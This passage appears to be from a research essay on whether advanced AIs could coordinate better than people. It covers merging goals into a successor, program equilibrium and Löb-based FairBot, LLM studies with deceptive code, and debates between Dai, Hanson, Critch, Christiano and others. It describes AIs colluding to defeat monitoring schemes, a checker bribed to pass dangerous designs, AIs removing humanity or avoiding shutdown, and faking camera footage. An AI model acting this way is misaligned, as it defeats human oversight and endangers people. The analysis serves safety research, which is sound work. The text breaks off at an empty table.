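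The exact weight doesn't matter much here. The northern factory makes paperclips as long as 60*w* is more than 30(1 − *w*), which is true for any *w* above one third. The southern factory makes staples for any *w* below two thirds. But suppose each factory could make 45 tons of either product. The successor would then use both factories to make whichever product had the larger weight, so a *w* of 0.51 would leave the staple-maker with nothing. The AIs could solve this by tossing a coin to decide whether *w* is 0 or 1. Each would then expect 45 tons, which is better than fighting.

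An ordinary treaty could also divide the factories, but someone would have to enforce it. Dai considers enforcement a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than bargaining. In his example, two countries both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could avoid this by rolling a ten-sided die, with B surrendering unless it comes up ten. But if B wins the roll, A can go to war anyway. B would then have to win both the roll and the war to stay independent, which lowers its chance from 10% to 1%, so it has little reason to accept the die. Merging removes this problem because an AI that has handed everything to the successor can no longer go to war.

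People have nothing quite like this. Noble families arranged marriages to avoid wars, and parents pass on some of their values along with their property. But as Dai points out, parents usually hand over their resources as late as possible, while the merging AIs would do so as soon as they could.

Merging is difficult. Each AI needs its goals in a form that it can give to a successor, and each has to verify that the successor has the agreed goals and that the other side has handed everything over. They also have to agree on the weights, which are meaningless without agreed units. If the paperclip-maker measured its output in kilograms, the same *w* would count each paperclip a thousand times as much.

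Different beliefs complicate the bargain further. Critch has shown that when two parties disagree about how the world works, the best joint plan shifts weight over time toward the party whose beliefs better predict what the successor observes, so each party in effect bets part of its share on being right.

### Commitment by reading code

AIs might also make binding agreements while staying separate. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs the programs, and each program can read the text of the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit this one:

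*If the other player's program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and nobody fines them for defecting.

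Tennenholtz also proved a general result for any number of players. Each player has a threat point, the best payoff it can get when all the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. Programs can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, provided every player gets at least its threat point. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat point is 1, so one player could always cooperate while the other cooperated only half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. This is a bad deal for the first player, but switching to a different program would get it at most 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Players can use programs that read each other's code to enforce an agreement, but they still have to settle which agreement to make.

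A program that cooperates only with identical programs is brittle, since renaming a variable is enough to prevent cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to warring cliques. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

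Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proof to get around this. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each is looking for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. It seems they could just as well both defect, but in fact they cooperate:

1. The first program cooperates if it can prove that the second will, and the second cooperates if it can prove that the first will.
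2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, each program can find the proof it needs, and both really do cooperate.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any statement S. If a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
4. Let S be "both programs cooperate". Step 2 proves the sentence in quotation marks, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of S. Both programs find it and cooperate.

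The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic. If the logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, getting 3 when it could have had 5. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

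These programs can search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. If *k* is large enough, two programs that defect unless they find a proof that the other will cooperate still cooperate. When the researchers described this match to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, roughly 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

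The reverse design cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two programs of this kind defect against each other when *k* is large, even though the design seems more trusting. The same theorem applies, but here the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of defection. Being able to read each other's code can therefore prevent cooperation as well as produce it, depending on what each agent does when it finds no proof.

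### Reading code in practice

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to prove things about arbitrary programs written by an adversary. In a 2013 tournament whose entrants could read each other's code, attempts at analysis went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the code and played at random. Critch and colleagues are more optimistic. They acknowledge that the time a naive proof search takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but conjecture that a better search would let two of their cooperative programs finish on an ordinary computer. Even so, their programs reward only opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, so an agent that is willing to cooperate may still meet defection if its code is tangled.

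Language models offer a less rigorous alternative, since they can read a program and judge what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive names removed, and 84% of the time with nearly every other name in the code also replaced by a meaningless string.

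Judgment this accurate might be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates only if it judges the agent to be a cooperator, and its judgment is right with probability *q*. A cooperator can expect 3*q*. A defector gets 5 if the partner misjudges it and 1 otherwise, so it can expect 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if *q* is at least 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, cooperating is worth 2.64 and defecting 1.48. But the strategies in the test came from a public library and weren't written to fool a reader. An agent with something to gain from being misread would be harder to judge.

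Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of an open-weight model, Kimi K2, write programs for each other to read. The researchers told one group of agents only to maximize their payoff, a cooperative group to do so without exploitation, and a deceptive group to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code, but this added little to their payoffs. In a simulated population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types could each become stable. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those told only to maximize their payoff came to dominate the population.

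These results are only modest evidence for coordination by reading code. Each encounter lasted ten rounds, so programs could respond to past moves, as people do. They also relied less on reading code after the first encounter. The games had only two players, each with full access to the other's previous program.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player reads the other's strategy, then either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out which choice the first player's implied. Of nine strategies, the most successful shared with exactly those players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. But Glass made seven of the nine strategies conditional, so the one that always took had few players to exploit. The model also applied each strategy as written, so no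 player could publish one strategy and follow another.

Deception is a serious problem outside the laboratory, because an AI that can choose what code to show could show whatever would make its partner cooperate and run something else. It also isn't clear why a company would let a competitor's AI read the inner workings of its own AI, and the company itself might be inspecting its AI for signs of collusion. Merging partly avoids the risk of deception, because both sides can watch the successor being built, but they would still have to make sure that neither had held anything back.

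### Why the agreement might leave people out

Yudkowsky directs his argument mainly at plans to control AIs by playing them off against each other. In his example, one superintelligence designs nanotechnology for people and another checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any agent that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this successor would divide the universe between the two of them.

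Neither AI needs to dislike people or care about the other AI. A program like FairBot defects against anyone whose cooperation it can't prove, and nobody can prove that a human will cooperate. People also can't verify what a superintelligence would do, so they can't credibly make their own cooperation depend on it. PrudentBot also defects against an agent that always cooperates.

One objection is that AIs with different goals should be rivals. If each wants to rebuild the world in its own way, an alliance between two of them is only temporary, and one of them might do better by siding with people. Yudkowsky answers that the AIs have something to gain from cooperating unless their goals are almost exactly opposed. Two AIs might both rather remove humanity and toss a coin for the universe than leave people able to switch them off. He also doubts that people could join the winning coalition,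 since membership depends on being able to predict the other members.

Others cite the example of European powers, which fought each other repeatedly yet divided most of Africa among themselves more or less peacefully. The people who lived there could not rely on whatever rules kept the peace in Europe. Hanson accepts that AIs could become powerful, but doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against people. When someone compared humanity's position to that of horses, he replied that horses hadn't built humans or brought each of them into horse society to serve a particular horse. AIs will start out working for different people and firms, which gives those people some influence over the AIs' goals and whom they deal with.

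People may be able to use some version of the second mechanism too. Critch and colleagues suggest that two human institutions could inspect each other's policies, staff and culture, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each is disposed to cooperate once it knows the other will, signing the statement is enough to make the prediction come true, without any legal penalty. Glass notes that people could also take part in a game played with written strategies. These versions depend on judgment instead of proof, and they work only if people understand the other party well enough to judge it. That may be possible with an AI of roughly human ability, but Yudkowsky is talking about far more capable AIs.

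People could also send an AI to negotiate for them, provided it could read the others' code and reliably served the people it represented. Yudkowsky responds that anyone who knew how to build an AI that would cooperate with people could build that, and would not need to play several AIs off against each other. His twenty superintelligences exclude humanity because none of them is working for it. His argument is therefore much stronger as a case against using rivalry to replace alignment than as a prediction about a world in which some AIs are aligned.

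### How much better AIs would be at coordinating

Hanson called it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating. He had argued earlier that coordination depends on many things besides values, so even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that blocked an emergency vehicle are a small example. Dai replied that most coordination costs in the real world seem to come from differences in values. Large companies, for example, lose a great deal to shirking, the monitoring meant to prevent it, and political infighting.

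Dai also gave Hanson a more general argument that doesn't depend on merging. AI designers will be able to explore a much wider range of minds than evolution did. Some of those minds will be far better than people at coordinating, and because coordination is a competitive advantage, designers or competition will tend to select them. This is a good reason to think such minds are possible, but it doesn't show how soon they will appear or whether people will still be in control when they do.

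Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people, but he disputes the timing. He expects the ability to grow gradually and to be only modestly above the human level when people hand over control of the world. On this view, people will never face a perfectly unified coalition while they are still in charge. They would see power becoming concentrated and could pull back if the harm became too great. Barnett also expects law, trade and compromise to last, because even powerful agents usually lose less that way than by going to war.

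But AIs might not have to coordinate perfectly to take power. People have staged successful coups with ordinary human abilities, and a group of somewhat more capable agents might succeed too. Barnett's argument also relies on people noticing the trend, which would be fairly easy if AIs signed contracts with each other but much harder if they reached agreements by each predicting what the others' code would do.

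Barnett also questions whether cooperation gives as much of an advantage as Dai supposes. Evolution often favors organisms that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves, and the same could happen among AIs. Dai answers that he means cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. That is a fair reply if the mechanism works, since FairBot gives nothing to a free rider, but it makes the argument depend on verification again.

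Another difficulty is that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, which are formulas for ranking outcomes, like the one the successor uses to rank combinations of paperclips and staples. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and whatever goals they have may be spread through billions of numbers. The essay on MIRI's site itself stresses that nobody understands what goes on inside them. Dai thinks AIs could do without a formula. They might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, then build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He concedes that they would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights.

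Dai expects AIs whose values can be separated from the rest of the system to outcompete those whose values can't, because AIs with separable values could merge and coordinate better. This assumes that they can be nearly as capable as the others, and there is little evidence either way.

Coordination might even be harder for AIs than for people. A person who breaks an agreement has a body that the police can find, while an AI might copy itself to another country. AIs could also differ from each other far more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Dai again answers that designers will search a wide range of minds and keep the ones that cooperate well. But that search would have to produce either a solution to the identity problem that reputation systems face or a way to make agreements that nobody can escape, which merging would provide if it worked.

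Dai argues that merging could create a problem for alignment research. Many researchers want advanced AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut it down or change it. But a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that rejects human control, because their successor would have to be either corrigible or not. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible AIs would be at a disadvantage against AIs that nobody can switch off, so a safety method that works well on a single system might leave that system unable to compete.

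## The view that a method must solve simple cases first

Dai worried about safety methods that work on one AI system but put it at a disadvantage among rivals. The reverse mistake, on another view, is to rely on a method for many AI systems and many principals when nobody can make it work for one of each.

Suppose someone claims that a method works for every group of agents. Two agents are a group, so the method has to work for two. If it fails there, the claim is false, however well the method does in larger groups. With W(*n*) standing for "the method works for *n* agents", the argument is:

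- If W(*n*) is true for every *n* from 2 upward, then W(2) is true.
- So if W(2) is false, W(*n*) is not true for every *n*.

This refutes only the claim that the method works for every group. A defender can still claim that it works for ten agents or more, which is sometimes reasonable because small groups aren't always easier. Reputation among strangers, for example, needs third parties who hear about past behavior, so it can't work with only two agents. But the defender should be able to say what the larger group adds. If a contract fails between two agents because neither can tell whether the other did its part, adding 98 more agents with the same problem probably won't help.

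The converse doesn't hold, since W(3) may be false even if W(2) is true. Success with two agents is some evidence for the method, because the method could have failed that test, but a third agent might bring a difficulty that never arises with two.

### Three different simple cases

People who argue from simple cases don't always mean the same one, which may be one AI working for one user, two equal agents, or agents of roughly human ability. These simplifications are independent. For example, a single AI with a single user could be superintelligent, and so could two equal agents.

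Critch and Krueger call aligning one AI with one user "the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into society, and think that more complex arrangements are very unlikely to go well without it. This simple case is a part of most larger arrangements, not just one example of a general claim. If Ana's agent doesn't do what she wants, a contract between her agent and Ben's may not help her, even if both agents keep it.

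Some safety methods have no single-system case to solve first. A bank that requires two keyholders to open its vault doesn't have to trust either of them alone, and testing one keyholder would not test the rule. Similarly, some proposals set AI systems that nobody fully trusts to check each other. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo claims that training agents together makes new safety techniques possible, such as teaching them the norms of a group. The simplest fair test of such a technique uses the smallest group in which it makes sense.

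Game theory usually begins with two equal agents, as in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Stefan Torges argues from this case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describing how two extremely intelligent agents, each aligned with its own developer, could still fail to reach a deal. If he is right, intelligence and alignment don't guarantee agreement between two agents, so they can't guarantee it in every group.

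Agents of human ability are the easy case for oversight, since people can read and judge their work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the models of its time in this range and concludes that researchers had not yet really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities start to generalize much better than its alignment does. Methods that worked on weaker systems could then stop working.

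Critch and Krueger give a plainer example of the same risk. People can switch off most machines that malfunction, but they may be unable to switch off an AI that runs a country's food distribution, or one that plans ahead to avoid being switched off. The long record of contracts and courts also comes from humans, so it can't by itself show that contracts would hold among far more capable agents.

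### Simple problems for very powerful machines

Soares proposed a different way to simplify in a 2015 essay for MIRI. He looked for problems worth working on by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". His example is a Jupiter-sized computer with one goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The goal is simple and computing power is no obstacle, yet Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program such a machine.

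An easier task helps to explain why. Suppose an indestructible box outputs questions, accepts answers and gives each answer a score. The computer can try every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It keeps the ones that fit its observations and uses them to predict which answers will score well. It can do this without analyzing how the hypotheses work internally.

Making diamond requires more than the easier task, because the computer has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count those bonded as diamond. It also has to keep finding them if it later models the world as protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. Programmers could try to avoid this by having a box give the computer a score for making diamond. But the solution to the easier task depended on its box being indestructible. If the box can be broken, the highest-scoring plan is probably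 to open it and change the score.

MIRI's essay compares this approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer with enough computing power could play it perfectly. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years after his paper. It didn't search every possible game, but it relied on the idea of searching through moves and replies. Soares thinks that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is probably missing an idea of this kind.

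Engineers do sometimes succeed without solving the simple case first. Soares acknowledged that trial and error had already produced many useful neural networks. Today's language models can also pursue goals that people describe in plain words, though no one first worked out how to program the diamond-maker. But Soares wants unusually high confidence that a superintelligent system is safe before anyone tests it in the real world, and he thinks trial and error can't provide that.

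Christiano also looks for failures in simple cases. In *My research methodology*, he says he wants a way of training AI that avoids "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects any training method for which he can tell one plausible story that ends this way. For instance, suppose an AI predicts what cameras will record under various plans and chooses the plan whose predicted footage people rate most highly. The AI might find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people attractive fake footage. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he looks for a better method because it could.

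His stories often involve unrealistically simple AI systems, such as one that reasons by deduction from a list of axioms. He defends this by saying that a method that fails on simple thinking will probably fail on complex thinking too. A larger, messier system is more likely to have a given good property in at least one part, but less likely to have it in every part. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being safe. At least one part is almost certainly safe, but the chance that all ten are safe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

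Christiano accepts that a method could more plausibly work for simple thinking and fail for complex thinking than the reverse. If so, he would start with the simple case and then move on to the harder one. When he wrote, he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure.

Both researchers simplify the problem without making the machine weak. Soares gives it unlimited computing power, and Christiano asks readers to imagine his simple systems as very capable. They were writing about single AI systems, but we can test coordination methods the same way, by checking whether two agents with simple, known goals and unlimited time to think could use them. FairBot passes this test, and the version with a limit on proof length is a step toward real computers.

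### A method that works for two agents and fails for three

Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide $1,000, and a majority can change the division at any time. With only two people, a majority means both of them. Once they have divided the whole sum, any change would give one of them less, and that person would vote against it. So any full division is stable, whether it is $500 each or $900 and $100.

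Now their colleague Cara joins, and two votes are enough. No division is stable any more. If we call the whole sum 1, the proof takes two lines:

1. In any full division, somebody has a share *s* greater than 0, so the other two together have 1 − *s*, which is less than the whole.
2. Those two can vote to divide the whole sum between themselves, and each can gain *s*/2.

For instance, suppose Ana and Ben have $500 each and Cara has nothing. Cara offers Ben $600 and keeps $400, and the two of them outvote Ana. Ana then offers Cara $500 and keeps $500, which leaves Ben with nothing. Ben can offer Ana $600 and keep $400, and so on without end.

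The same majority voting rule produces a stable division with two agents but not with three, so W(2) is true and W(3) is false. The agents are equally capable and want the same thing, so neither a capability gap nor a strange goal explains the failure.

The example also shows a limit of the usual definition of equilibrium, which considers only one agent deviating at a time. Cara can't overturn a division alone, but she can do it with Ben. In a group of two, the only possible coalition is the whole group, but a group of three contains three pairs, each of which might gain at the third member's expense. A method that withstands any single agent defecting may therefore still fail when two defect together.

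Committees of three do divide budgets in practice. They may have a rule against reopening decisions or a chair who controls what comes to a vote, and people eventually get tired of arguing. Fatigue may not stop AI agents that can make thousands of proposals a minute. Requiring all three to agree would make every full division stable again, but it would also let any one agent block a decision until the others paid for its vote. Adding a third agent therefore requires a rule or some other limit on bargaining that two agents did not need.

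### Whether work on groups should wait

The special-case argument concerns only what a successful method must be able to do, so it doesn't imply that researchers should solve alignment for one AI and one user before they study larger arrangements. An airplane needs an engine to fly, but one team can design the wings while another builds the engine.

Critch and Krueger argue for preparing early for arrangements more complex than single/single delegation. They expect research on single/single delegation to help with those arrangements, but they distinguish the benefits of research from those of deployment. If a breakthrough made it possible to build AI systems that reliably serve one user each, and companies promptly released several of them to different users, that progress would cause harm by creating multi/multi delegation among systems whose designers had not accounted for how the systems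 would affect each other.

In a thought experiment about the speed of such a change, Critch and Krueger imagine that ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than they can today. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but if the fastest-growing industries were polluting ones, those industries could wreck the environment before anyone responded. They also mention the First World War, in which generals used machine guns and mustard gas with outdated tactics. As a hopeful example, they cite the engineers who created and govern the internet's basic protocols through a community with no formal hierarchy.

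Critch later went further, rating research on making AI reliable in unfamiliar situations among the least helpful areas for preventing human extinction, mainly because companies already have strong reasons to do it. He thought computational social choice, which studies how computers can combine many people's preferences into one decision, was much more valuable. Better single/single alignment would give everyone more power to get what they want, but he didn't think this would automatically make society safer. He wanted AI systems that fit into society from the start, partly by being visibly fair and beneficial to people other than their users.

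Christiano, who thinks AI systems will face much the same coordination problems as people, questioned these priorities. Part of the dispute is about how companies decide when to release a system. Critch's view is roughly that if a company waits until a system's reliability reaches 6 out of 10, better alignment research may get it there two years sooner, but the released system will still score 6.

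Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability and speed add up to 10. A system with a reliability of 4 needs a speed of 6. If alignment research raises its reliability to 6, the company can release it at a speed of 4, so people get a slower but more reliable system. In this model, alignment research changes what people receive as well as when they receive it.

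Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so much that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. He also noted that many of the companies' plans are confidential, and they left the question open. They also differed over what "aligned" means. Critch objected to treating it as a yes-or-no property, because numbers very close to 1 can behave very differently from 1. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

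Christiano considered alignment one of the best ways to deal with AI systems that pursue goals nobody wants, but he didn't claim it was the most important thing to work on. For the problems that would remain, he favored improving institutions directly and making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do either. So he and Critch agree that groups of AI systems will create problems of their own, but disagree about how much technical research on such groups would help.

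Ngo takes a middle position. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, he expects people to deploy advanced AI as collectives of many copies that share what they learn. Yet he told a commenter that he didn't currently think this should change alignment research much. He did give one example of how a second agent can make a test of the first misleading. People may be confident that an AI will behave safely in almost all situations, but an adversary who makes threats will deliberately choose extreme ones.

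### Why the AIs might not solve the problem themselves

A natural argument for waiting is that once people can align one AI with one user, they can ask their AIs to work out how to cooperate. A participant in the discussion with Critch suggested that even uncooperative AIs would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw some chance that the others would do the same.

Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk article that people can't safely leave the problem to the AIs, and he compares it with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense both were aligned with human values, yet they came close to causing one. He thinks making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a peaceful outcome.

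His main example is a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| | Stravinsky | Bach |
|---|---|---|
| **Stravinsky** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Stravinsky together gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4, but going to Bach together gives more equal shares. Suppose the row agent always maximizes the total and the column agent always prefers equal shares. Both rules are reasonable and neither is selfish, but the row agent goes to Stravinsky, the column agent goes to Bach, and both get 0.

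If one agent chooses first and the other can see the choice, the second will follow. The danger is greater when both commit at the same time, or when they repeat the game and each holds out, hoping the other will give in. An agent might also have committed to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit it. Two agents with different ideas of fairness could then go to war over territory that both would rather divide.

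The agents could try to agree on a rule for choosing concerts. But maximizing the total payoff favors the row agent and equal shares favor the column agent, so they would disagree about the rule too. Tossing a coin would be better for both than staying apart, but the row agent could hold out for a coin weighted toward Stravinsky. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Agents can also have incompatible beliefs, as when one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff.

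When several cooperative outcomes compete, as they do here, this is a good answer to the argument for waiting. It is weaker for cases like the shared computing budget, where the four colleagues could easily recognize an equal split as fair. Torges grants that advanced AIs may be reasonable enough to work out an acceptable rule together, but he doesn't think their training will necessarily make them so.

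Independent development makes incompatible rules more likely, because each system learns to deal with the partners it meets in training. Torges compares this to growing up in different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In a study by Henrich and colleagues, the average offer from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while averages across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Torges thinks the evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less well with each other is weak, since they may simply distrust strangers.

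He thinks today's developers are in a better position to agree, partly because they know less. Suppose two companies must choose a rule for the concert game before they know which side their AI will be on, and each side is equally likely. Maximizing the total gives each company (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, while equal shares give each 2, so both prefer to maximize the total. If they wait until they know their sides, they will disagree.

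Developers could make their systems compatible, for example by coordinating on training environments or on guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also build a single system together. Torges tends to prefer a single system because it removes bargaining between AIs, although its owners would still have to agree on what it should do. But he suspects developers would usually choose compatible systems, which avoid the trouble of merging two organizations. Another possibility is to require developers to test each new system against existing ones. Later systems would then adapt to the first, but this could encourage developers to race to be first.

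### When small cases build towards large ones

A large group is sometimes just a collection of small ones. If agents deal with each other only in pairs, and no deal affects anyone outside it, a method that works for every pair works for the whole group. An agreement between two sellers to raise prices doesn't meet this condition, because it makes their customers pay more.

Researchers can also extend a method one agent at a time if they have a reason to think that success with *n* agents leads to success with *n* + 1. Dividing money by unanimous vote has this property. However many agents join, once all the money is divided, any change still takes some from an agent who can veto it. Majority voting lacks this property because going from two agents to three removes each agent's veto.

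The simple case also has to include whatever might break the method. MIRI's essay describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One design had none of the usual capacitors and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation without radio waves would never have revealed this possibility. Similarly, a test of AI agents could miss a serious problem if it left out their ability to message each other privately or copy themselves.

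Even a sound result about a small case may come too late to help with a large one. Critch and Krueger warn that people may need to understand multi/multi delegation very soon after they solve the single/single case. Societies usually learn from a premature release and correct its mistakes, but nobody could do so after one that caused human extinction.

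## The view that solving coordination leaves alignment unsolved

In their warning, Critch and Krueger assume that people will have to do this work themselves. A more hopeful claim is that AIs will do it for them. An AI that wants to make full use of many agents must find out which ones share its goals and must keep its subordinates loyal. On this view, it will have to solve the open problems of alignment, and people might benefit from its solutions.

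*Solving coordination won't solve alignment* is a reply to a tweet that made this claim. It argues that an AI can get nearly all the benefits of coordination without shaping what a new mind wants or overseeing a mind more capable than itself.

Suppose an AI has to translate a 1,000-page manual overnight, so it starts a hundred copies of itself and gives each one ten pages. The copies run on the same trained model and differ only in their instructions and context. A copy can still go wrong, for example by following an instruction that someone planted in the manual. But the original AI reads as well as the copies do, so it can check their pages and restart any copy that misbehaves. It still has to deal with the hidden information and hidden effort that Rauba and colleagues describe, but it doesn't need to know how training gave the copies their goals.

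Independent AIs from different makers can't rely on being alike to coordinate, but reputations, deposits and proofs about code could still help them. None of these depends on understanding how goals form. For example, a company can rely on a supplier's deposit without knowing why the supplier wants the money back.

Some of the AIs' tools, such as a reliable test for whether a copy has changed its goals, might still help alignment research. The argument is also weaker for large groups, because a hundred copies working together might produce something that no single copy could check. The essay offers no evidence that nearly all the gains come from working with copies and peers. If most of the gains came from working with smarter agents, the problem of overseeing a more capable mind would return.

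### Building a smarter successor

The essay allows one exception. An AI that builds a successor smarter than itself is in the same position as people building AI today.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, explains why training a more capable successor should worry an AI. Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for making paperclips, and it makes them by bending wire. It may come to value bending wire for its own sake, much as people value food without thinking about how many descendants it will help them have. The AI then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but the original AI wanted bent wire and now has a powerful competitor for metal.

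AI systems do learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

The AI can't copy its real goals into the successor, because it can't pick them out of its own neural network. Making an exact copy of itself avoids retraining but may not help. If the AI wants to maximize the wire that *it* bends, the copy will want to maximize the wire that the copy bends, and the two will compete.

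Salib concludes that an AI which cares about its goals would put off improving itself until it had solved alignment. He notes that most people can understand why AI self-improvement is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AIs acquire these abilities in the same order, they will understand the danger before they can build more capable successors, and they will be able to build those successors before they can align them. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

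This is the best case for the hopeful claim, since it gives AIs a strong reason to work on alignment. But that reason comes from building successors, and better coordination might make the work less urgent. Salib suggests that AIs could coordinate to maintain a joint pause, which would remove the danger that a rival builds a dangerous successor first. They would still want the benefits of improvement, but they could wait for them.

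A pause would also have to include AIs that don't care what a successor wants. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) asked how an AI could make itself smarter without losing its values. The commenter faul_sname replied that if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor that might not share their goals, the one that doesn't care will build it. KvmanThinking thought such an AI would be very unusual, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to want its successor to share it.

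That reply works for an agent with lasting goals about the world, but many tasks don't require such goals. As faul_sname pointed out, an AI told to speed up some code would be very unlikely to investigate whether the code might someday train a rival. If it only wants to finish the task, a successor with different goals wouldn't interfere with that. Another commenter, Josh Snider, noted that companies had already used earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT to help create later ones. So AIs can help build successors before anyone has solved alignment, although those systems weren't deciding whether a successor should exist.

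*Solving coordination won't solve alignment* makes the same point about AIs that follow instructions. An obedient AI told to build a smarter model will do so whether or not the result is aligned with anyone. The essay guesses that indifferent AIs are at least as likely as AIs that guard their goals, but calls this "highly contestable." An obedient AI would also work on alignment if asked, and could be very useful, but people would have to decide to do the research and check the results.

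Even an AI that solved alignment might solve it only for itself. If it found a way to make its successor want bent wire, that method would help people only if the AI shared it or already wanted what they want. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that AIs that can edit themselves will probably make improvements, but not necessarily the ones people would like. Salib himself warns that if people build superhuman AIs directly, those AIs would probably solve alignment first and use it to create still more powerful systems with goals that people don't share.

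### Measuring alignment and cooperation separately

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes the distinction between alignment and coordination. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome gives each agent and each principal a payoff. The principals' welfare is their average payoff, and their *welfare regret* is the highest possible average minus the one they get. A regret of 0 means that the agents couldn't have done better for the principals as a group.

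Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, help to explain the regret:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How well an agent does for itself, given what the others do |
| **Collective** | How closely the agents' preferences match each other's | How far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium by working together |

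Individual capability measures how far an agent's payoff is from the worst available to it, as a share of the range between its worst and best available payoffs. Collective capability, for agents that make no individual mistakes, is measured from the average payoff in their worst equilibrium. It is the share of the gap between that average and the best possible average that the agents are sure to close, whether through contracts, social norms or proofs about each other's code.

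The shared computing budget showed that perfectly aligned agents can still face a prisoner's dilemma. Sourbut and colleagues show that the loss can be almost as large as the payoffs allow. In their version, each agent's payoffs are again the same as its principal's:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
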